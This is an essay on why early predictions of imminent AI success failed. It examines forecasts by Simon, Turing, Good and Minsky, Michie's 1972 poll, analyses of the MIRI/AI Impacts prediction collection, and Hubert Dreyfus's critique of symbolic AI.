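# Why Predictions of Imminent Success in AI and Robotics Have Repeatedly Failed

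## What was predicted and what happened

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or planning a journey. The field took shape in the mid-1950s, and some of its founders soon predicted when it would succeed. Most of the famous dates passed without the promised machine. The best-known predictions come from a speech that Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave on 14 November 1957 at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, who worked at both Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and it was published in early 1958 as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

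Operations research applies mathematics to the running of factories, stocks and timetables. Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved with a known and practicable calculation. He said a problem could be ill-structured in three ways: its essential variables might be words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy; its goal might be vague; or there might be no practical algorithm for it. Most important decisions, in his view, were ill-structured, but computers could now attack them with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post, reprints the main passages of his talk.

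He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

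None of the four had clearly come true by the end of 1967. Chess is the easiest to judge, because there is a recognised champion to beat. The best programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of failed forecasts. Conversable Economist notes that IBM's Deep Blue, running on a vastly more powerful computer, did not beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match until 1997. That was forty years after the prediction, which had allowed ten. At least one listener, a chess expert, claimed to have expected the prediction to fail. In a recollection reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says he had looked at the articles on the RAND chess program, the basis of the prediction, and laughed "because I knew too much about chess". He wrote this long afterwards and misdated the speech by a year, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general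 thought.

The predicted theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But people had posed the question, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it, and mathematicians can disagree about how important the result was.

The other two predictions are harder to judge. For music, Simon cited the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and said a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting. But he did not say how many critics would have to accept the later music, or which ones. Newell and Simon did their best to make the psychology forecast come true, and their *Human Problem Solving* of 1972 was highly influential. The notes in University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* list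 several later authors, writing as late as 1988, who held that programs are theories or languages for theories. Because this view still needed defending in the 1980s, it had presumably not become normal practice for most psychologists by 1967.

Simon also made a broader claim without a date. He said that machines now existed that could think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Today people would call this human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, finds it unclear what Simon meant by "a visible future", though next to the ten-year predictions it sounds like a matter of decades.

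### Other forecasts, 1950 to 1970

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count a statement as a prediction only if events could falsify it, and they recommend extracting the falsifiable part before judging anything else. This matters for the early record, which mixes precise forecasts with hopes and slogans.

The table applies that test to the main forecasts besides Simon's. Two of the original sources are easy to consult: Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. The table uses Muehlhauser's wording for the forecasts by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Muehlhauser consulted many of the originals. The claim by the psychologist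 Frank Rosenblatt comes from the press, as reported in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*.

| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator has at most a 70 per cent chance of telling computer from person | About 2000 | Missed; language models reached this standard in the mid-2020s |
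| 1950 | Turing | One can speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" | End of the century | Too vague to score; people still contradicted it in 2000 |
| 1955 | McCarthy and colleagues | "A significant advance" on language, abstraction, human problem solving or self-improvement | End of summer 1956 | Below McCarthy's own expectations; "significant" has no definition |
| 1958 | Rosenblatt, in Popular Science | It would be possible to build brains that reproduce on an assembly line and are "conscious of their existence" | None | Not checkable |
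| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989, if it comes within a century at all | Missed |
| 1962 | Good | A machine designs better machines, and science develops explosively | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so roughly the 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | A machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

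Alan Turing's first forecast is the most exact of them. In his imitation game, an interrogator puts written questions to a machine and a person and has to decide which is which. Turing forecast how often the interrogator would be right, which Armstrong and colleagues restate as a 30 per cent pass rate for the machine by 2000. He also predicted that the machine would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, about six thousand times the roughly 165,000 in the computer then running at Manchester. This part of the forecast held up. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, and by 2000 an ordinary office computer could store more than that, but the program had not appeared. Later in the paper, Turing reckoned that sixty programmers, each producing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish it in fifty years if they wasted nothing. He treated the task as a large but known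 amount of writing.

Turing called these statements beliefs and conjectures, and he defended conjectures as a way to suggest useful lines of research. In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda".

The Dartmouth proposal asked for ten men and two months. Its four signatories were Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who founded information theory, and John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College. The proposal makes three claims, which have fared differently. The first is an undated conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. One unsuccessful summer cannot refute that. The second is the dated hope in the table. The third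 is that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", though McCarthy and his colleagues granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain.

Fifty years later McCarthy recalled that the workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought", a remark Muehlhauser quotes from a history of the field. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal wildly inaccurate but conclude that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Nobody had better credentials than the proposers. Rochester had designed a commercial computer, the IBM 701, and Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Judged leniently, the summer forecast might even count as correct, since Newell and Simon arrived at Dartmouth with a working program that proved theorems.

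Rosenblatt's case is less clear-cut. His perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units in which training sets the strength of each connection. Its competence came mainly from training on examples, whereas most programs of the time ran on rules written by hand. The Mark I version had 400 light sensors, and according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, the *New York Times* of 13 July 1958 presented it as an electronic brain that "teaches itself". A small laboratory perceptron did learn, from a few examples, to recognise letters, simple geometric figures and simplified images from aerial photographs, but it was far from being a self-reproducing conscious brain.

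It is hard to establish how much of the extravagance was Rosenblatt's own. Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the popular press had handled the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a Frankenstein monster. He was far more modest in his own account of the machine, comparing the understanding of human experience and intelligence to physics before Newton. If he thought the basic principles were still undiscovered, he was not obviously promising a finished product, although he might still have expected one to follow quickly once they were known.

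Good deserves more attention than he usually gets because he gave ranges and revised them. In a lecture at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York (Good 1959), he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put the central date at 1979. The guess was conditional on its arriving within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978, at a cost of anywhere from about 50 million to 5 billion dollars. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would cost many times more, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. One would then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. Muehlhauser found that by 1970 Good had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. His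 central date had slipped fifteen years in eleven, and no such machine had been built by 2004, the latest date in any of his ranges.

Minsky became more confident during the 1960s. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. Neither "generation" nor "few compartments" is exact, but a reader in 1967 would hardly have thought he meant the twenty-first century. Two better-known quotations from the period are less reliable than their fame suggests: Simon's from 1960 about machines doing all of a man's work, and one from 1970 that Minsky denied having said.

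### The Logic Theorist

These were intelligent people with results to show. Their strongest was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, a programmer at RAND, began in the autumn of 1955. It proved theorems in elementary logic from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. The program had to find its proofs, whereas checking a proof somebody else has written is, as Simon told his audience in Pittsburgh, routine for a computer.

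A short example gives the idea. Write ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "implies". The program has to prove

(p → ¬p) → ¬p

which means that if a statement implies its own denial, the statement is false. One of the axioms is (A ∨ A) → A. The program starts from the goal and looks for an axiom of similar shape. Both expressions are implications, and their right-hand sides match if A stands for ¬p. Making that substitution throughout the axiom gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. One difference remains, an "or" where the goal has an "implies". But the book defines X → Y as shorthand for ¬X ∨ Y, so that ¬p ∨ ¬p is just another way of writing p → ¬p. Replace the one with the other and the theorem is proved.

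Harder theorems took several steps. If the goal is B and the program already has a theorem of the form A → B, it can make A its new goal and look for something that leads to A. *Allen Newell*, in *This Could Be Important*, also describes working backwards from a goal and setting subgoals, two techniques taken from human problem solvers. Newell had learned to think in these terms as an undergraduate. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) says he took every class given by the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* taught a heuristic approach to problems.

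If every goal offers ten possible steps, a five-step proof must be found among 100,000 sequences, and a ten-step proof among ten billion. This exponential growth in the number of cases as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and colleagues had already remarked that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient. To avoid trying every sequence, the Logic Theorist used heuristic search. It explored possible steps towards the goal and used rules of thumb, such as similarity of shape, to skip the unpromising ones. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant chapter of the *Principia*, one of them more neatly than Whitehead and Russell had.

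The program also set the pattern for what people now call symbolic AI, systems that manipulate explicit symbols by human-written rules. In this report, a formalism is the kind of representation and procedure that engineers use to build a system. Symbolic rules are one formalism, and a trained neural network is another. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to invent programming languages to write the program. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* reports that they next used these languages for a chess program and for the General Problem Solver, which shaped work in AI for almost a decade.

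Optimism followed easily, because educated people had regarded logical proof as one of the highest things a mind can do, and a slow machine with a tiny memory had just produced some proofs. The method seemed to apply beyond logic, since people use goals, subgoals and rules of thumb to solve most kinds of problems. With the rules of chess in place of the axioms, the same approach yields a chess player. Simon also cited a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and another that played "a pretty fair game" of checkers. All this had appeared within a few years, so ten more seemed like a long time.

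Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in a history quoted by Muehlhauser, write that the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. The researchers assumed that a few principles underlie all intelligence, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. For those who held this belief, the ten-year chess prediction was also a prediction about understanding intelligence in general. The belief had an obvious weakness, since, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck observe, some brilliant chess players are not otherwise exceptional, and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

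Simon did warn his listeners that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". But I think his argument had a larger gap. His definition of ill-structured problems included three difficulties, and the Logic Theorist answered only two of them. It dealt with symbols where earlier programs had dealt with numbers, and it managed without a guaranteed algorithm, but it did not address the vague goal. In logic and chess, the rules are complete and a machine can check whether it has succeeded, but nobody can check a sick-leave policy this way.

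The researchers who wrote these programs were among the first to run into their limits. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a memoir by Simon, describes how Newell turned after the first burst of activity to the inflexibilities that kept such models from growing into a general theory of the mind, a problem he worked on for over thirty years. Elsewhere, the people who funded the research were disappointed too. An AI winter is a period in which failed expectations reduce funding and interest. The phrase dates from 1984, when, according to Muehlhauser, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used it at a panel discussion to warn colleagues where the decade's enthusiasm could lead. Historians have since applied it to the 1970s as well.

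People still disagree about why the forecasts failed. Some think researchers chose the wrong formalism, and that more work on hand-written rules and search would never have produced general intelligence. Others think researchers underestimated how much is involved in language, perception and everyday knowledge. The computers may also have been too weak, in which case some of the ideas might have worked on better machines. Still others blame the forecasters, who had little feedback on their long-range guesses and good reasons to impress sponsors and the press. And the record may be less bad than its reputation, if later writers have repeated the boldest predictions but left out the conditions attached to them and the colleagues who disagreed.

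## How bad the early record really was

People who doubt today's forecasts often quote the same few early ones. Muehlhauser, who read many early forecasts in context, agrees that hopes for human-level AI were most exaggerated between 1956 and 1973. But he thinks later writers have made some of the best-known forecasts sound wilder than they were.

### Simon in 1960 and *Life* in 1970

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", in a passage on how people and machines would divide work. He expected the division to follow comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively best. A firm may leave a job to a person even though a machine could do it, because the machine is worth more elsewhere. Simon expected people to keep jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings,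 such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In organisations, he expected people to do only "somewhat less" of the day-to-day work and somewhat more of the upkeep of the system.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI at all. In context, Simon's economic forecast was moderate, and events up to 1980 did not obviously refute it. The context does much less to defend his technical forecast, which failed. Simon opened the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", and the two forecasts are compatible. Comparative advantage still applies when machines are better at everything, so he could expect people to go on driving bulldozers and also believe that a machine could drive them.

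The case for setting aside the *Life* quotation is stronger. In November 1970 the magazine ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. He also reported that some of Minsky's colleagues thought this was wishful and wanted to allow fifteen years.

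According to a history by Daniel Crevier that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. In a later interview he called it made up. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never gave him a demonstration. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier says it could barely navigate straight corridors.

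So the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky thought, but his own recollection is not much better. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing such a range before 1981, or McCarthy giving one before 1977. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's record includes his failed 1967 forecast.

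### What other researchers expected

Most early AI publications give no date for human-level machines. Muehlhauser suggests that many researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. His one clear example is Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and asked how long he would have to wait.

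Shannon called Pierce's position very sound. He thought pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer that might be very hard to invent. In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he put machines that outsmart people "a long way in the future", if they came at all. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He allowed fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners before then, but said the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

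Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject at the time, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. Nobody can test this guess, and he made it knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

A handful of sceptics cannot tell us what the typical researcher believed, and nobody seems to have asked until 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from that year of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. (The figures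 add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Almost three quarters of the respondents looked beyond 1992, so the field does not seem to have expected success within the decade. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) takes the median answer as fifty years, longer than in almost all the surveys since. It also notes that 63 people answered, far more than all the other forecasters from before 1980 in the collection Grace was using.

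But most respondents were wrong too, though their predictions took longer to fail than Simon's. The two earlier groups together, 59 per cent of respondents, expected human-level systems by 2022, and few people would say that such a system existed then. The fifty-year median also partly reflects the answer options. There seem to have been only five, with none between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected human-level systems in thirty-five years had to round up or down. If the estimates of the 32 per cent who chose fifty years were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

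Little else is known about how the poll worked. *Michie Survey*, a page by the AI Impacts research project on the future of AI, notes that it is unclear whether Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, ran the poll himself. It also says that almost all participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent unless most of them chose exactly twenty. Michie called the results samples of subjective opinion and wrote that there was no objective basis for forecasting. He was still hopeful about the near term. He listed seven abilities that a primitive but complete thinking system would need, including planning, recovering from errors and learning general rules from experience. Each existed in some experimental program, and he thought that complete working models "now seem not very far off". He did not say how long it would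 take to get from there to near-human performance.

The poll's date also matters. By 1972 researchers had seen sixteen years of slow progress since Dartmouth, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have said in 1960. They also had reasons to sound careful. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) studied a meeting on the social effects of machine intelligence that Michie organised at Lake Como in June 1972. The ten participants, who included McCarthy, claimed that it was too early to speculate about such effects. Powell argues from archival papers that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. People have less reason to pose in an opinion poll than at a conference, but the cautious answers of the 1970s were not necessarily more sincere than the predictions of the 1950s.

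Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. In his reading, the promises made during the boom of the early 1980s were mostly about commercially useful products, though people often count that boom as a second round of the same mistake. Companies were then investing in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts he consulted has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. He calls the evidence mixed. Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build "intelligent computers", and he found several early forecasts that are missing from the collection. If he is right, the disappointments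 of the 1980s were real, but they were mostly not failed predictions of human-level AI like Simon's and Good's.

### Counting the forecasts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, began that collection by having two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of those 95 to a single year so that they could compare them.

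Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date by hand. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If the forecaster named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert. If someone predicted only a less than human or a superhuman machine, he kept the date unchanged. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the work, he says this involved "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls". Applied to Good's range of 1972 to 1989, the midpoint rule gives 1980, a year later than Good's own central date. The error can be much larger. "In about 100 years" becomes 100 years, but "within about 100 years" may become 50, though the two speakers probably meant much the same.

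Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years, so most of them had to be badly wrong whatever happened. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular sayings. The first is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but late enough that the deadline falls after the forecaster's career. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the non-expert ones. The forecasts do cluster in this range, but nearly two thirds lie outside it, and Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer it. They were more troubled that the expert and non-expert forecasts showed such similar patterns.

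The other saying, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts later found that the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

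Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results before they looked at the data. Research on expert judgement suggests that specialists do well when a task repeats, when it can be broken into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone predicting the first human-level machine is judging a unique event, usually decades away, and may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, meaning steady work and money, from insight. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's power treats the whole task as grind, so it works only if no new ideas are needed.

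These arguments give good reason to expect large errors from forecasters without feedback, but those forecasters could just as well have been too pessimistic. Nearly all the early forecasters who gave dates were too optimistic, so something else must have made them optimistic, unless people have mainly collected the optimistic forecasts.

### The re-analysis

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts revised the collection in 2015, removing survey results, duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and items that were not about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. It replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while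 "not by 2080" gives only the second. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

On these figures, forecasters before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. The share expecting AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so this similarity is weak evidence about the field's founders. Only six forecasts were from before 1980, and all six predicted AI in less than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because it treats the six as independent and the early researchers knew one another's views. Minsky,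 for example, said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his. Still, the six fit the common impression that the forecasts published in the field's first years were unusually bold.

AI Impacts also rejects Armstrong and Sotala's argument that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. They had based it on finding the same spread of waiting times in the 15 forecasts that had already failed as in the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that short forecasts should be overrepresented among the failures even if forecasters' habits never change, because short forecasts expire sooner. Suppose that at the end of 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people each publish a forecast, one of 10 years, one of 20 and one of 30. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine have failed: all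 three 10-year forecasts, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Short forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. So if the failures have the same spread as the whole collection, forecasters' habits probably did change.

Always predicting human-level AI in twenty-odd years can be reasonable. Someone who gives it a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any one year will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead, however long the wait has been. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable expectations look the same after time has passed, but it still counts the similarity between earlier and later forecasts as some evidence that forecasters were not using what they had learned in the meantime.

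### Who publishes a date and who remembers it

All these counts depend on who is in the collection, which is small and not very diverse. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, so 65 is about one in twenty. Muehlhauser assigned 5 of the 65 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, which together make up 71 per cent. (He gives 29 for the rest, probably a slip for 19, since 29 would bring the total to 75.) The people who compiled the list worked for an institute with ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

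Forecasts also varied with the forecaster's occupation. AI Impacts separated researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work specifically on human-level systems, from other AI researchers. Among forecasts since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. It was 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six people from other backgrounds. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85 per cent of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. AGI researchers might know more than their colleagues, or they might underestimate the work left in their own projects, as people commonly do. Or optimists might be more likely to choose to work on AGI. Grace says the data fit all three explanations, though she finds it hard to imagine that the choice of field plays no part.

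AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this selection effect likely accounts for a gap of up to about two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, and perhaps several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The same effect must have existed in the 1950s, when hardly anyone would have joined such a new field without expecting it to make progress. It would make the founders' forecasts too early even if each founder reasoned well from what he knew.

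People who volunteer a date are also a selected group, since they often have something exciting to say, while survey respondents did not choose the subject. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. Three surveys had dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three fell within the expected range, and one was two years earlier. The samples are small and the matching is rough, but a gap of about a decade seems plausible. That gap may partly explain why Michie's respondents sound so much calmer than the six early forecasters.

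Selective memory distorts the record further. "Within twenty years" is more quotable than Shannon's remark about a distant bridge, and a magazine could build an article around a forecast of three to eight years but hardly around one of four to four hundred. Forecasts with near dates also expire first, so at any time they are overrepresented among the failures. A sceptic in 1980 could already have mocked Simon, but would have had to wait until 2022 to judge most of Michie's respondents.

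One remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at their forecasts, as Luu did in *futurist predictions* by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The four signatories of the Dartmouth proposal make a similar, if tiny, sample, since they were selected for leading the field in 1955. Minsky expected human-level AI within a generation. Moravec claimed in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Shannon thought human-level AI was a long way off, and Muehlhauser reports no forecast by Rochester. On this count, two of the four were too early by decades.

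## The view that the formalisms were wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued at length in the 1960s that AI researchers had chosen the wrong formalism. Muehlhauser calls this the most substantive critique of the early years and tentatively guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time.

According to Brey (2001), RAND hired the philosopher Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon, who vigorously criticised his report when they saw it. The report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

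### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. In 1959, for example, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program was proving school theorems. A year later Gelernter wrote that almost no expert would still deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. No such theorems had appeared. Dreyfus thought that in each area people have an ability that lets them avoid the difficulty that had stopped the programs.

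In chess the difficulty was the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon had published the spoken thoughts of a player who noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and then worked out, move by move, what he could do about it. Dreyfus called this move-by-move work "counting out" and agreed that computers can do it, but he explained the noticing differently. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by consciously checking every piece and every possible defender. If he had checked them unconsciously, and done it well, it would be odd for him to switch to slow conscious counting instead of finding the best move unconsciously too. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, although the player never considered them one by one, much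 as people are aware of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. He called this fringe consciousness, after a phrase of the psychologist William James.

People solving a problem can pick out what is essential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic exercises that first solved a simplified version of the problem and then used the solution as a guide. To simplify, it ignored operations that make small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", and kept those that make large ones, such as turning "P or P" into "P". The programmers themselves had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before they wrote the program. Dreyfus argued that the insight lay in this sorting. A program that sorted its own operations would need some way to tell which changes matter, and a second program written to work that out would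 need one too.

In language, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches when said to a child in a crowd and a mile when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were built. The listener makes the meaning only as exact as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer needed every meaning settled in advance, which leads to a circle because the meaning of each word depends on the others. He found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether either side can force mate, and working those out requires knowing which pieces are in danger. He thought recognising a face or a painter's style took all these abilities at once.

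Dreyfus thought researchers stayed confident because they assumed that all thinking consists of simple, determinate steps, even when people are unaware of taking them. He called this the associationist assumption and considered the evidence for it circular. If a person's report matched the steps of a program, Newell and Simon counted this as support. If the person reported no such steps, they supposed that he had taken them unconsciously. In one comparison between the General Problem Solver and a human subject, they carefully noted five discrepancies but, Dreyfus complained, never explained them.

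Another argument was that the brain obeys physical laws and a digital computer can in principle solve the equations that describe it, so a computer should be able to do whatever a brain does. Dreyfus accepted that this was possible in principle but denied that this showed that people think in steps. A chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating anything, although a computer could calculate the result. Nobody knew the brain's equations, and he thought that solving even the simplest of them would take far too long.

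Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), split the assumption into four. The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches, and the psychological one is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information. The epistemological assumption is that rules can capture whatever people know how to do, even if people do not follow those rules in their heads. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate, independent facts that could be listed. An engineer can give up the first two, since a program need not resemble a brain or a mind to work. But if the other two are false, nobody can write down the knowledge that a rule-based program needs.

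### What he claimed about computers in general

One can accept Dreyfus's criticism of the programs of 1965 without accepting his views on digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues find the criticism remarkably accurate for an outsider to AI. They also think his reasoning was often sound, as when he predicted that computers would have trouble with ambiguity. In their view, researchers should at least have started checking whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling continued.

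His broader claim was that progress had a limit and was probably close to it. He expected computers to do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses or elementary logic. He expected them to make only a little progress in complex formal systems such as chess, and none in the everyday use of language and judgement. He thought significant progress in these last two areas would require an entirely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only known example, so his argument ruled out intelligence only in digital machines.

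He used a bet on a horse race to argue that the limit was more than a temporary difficulty. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results are usually enough to choose a bet. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and there is no end to the facts that could matter. A machine could never finish examining them all, and if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. This argument is much more ambitious than his survey of stalled programs, and it fits poorly with his admission a few pages earlier that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages intelligibly and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, despite its ambiguous clues.

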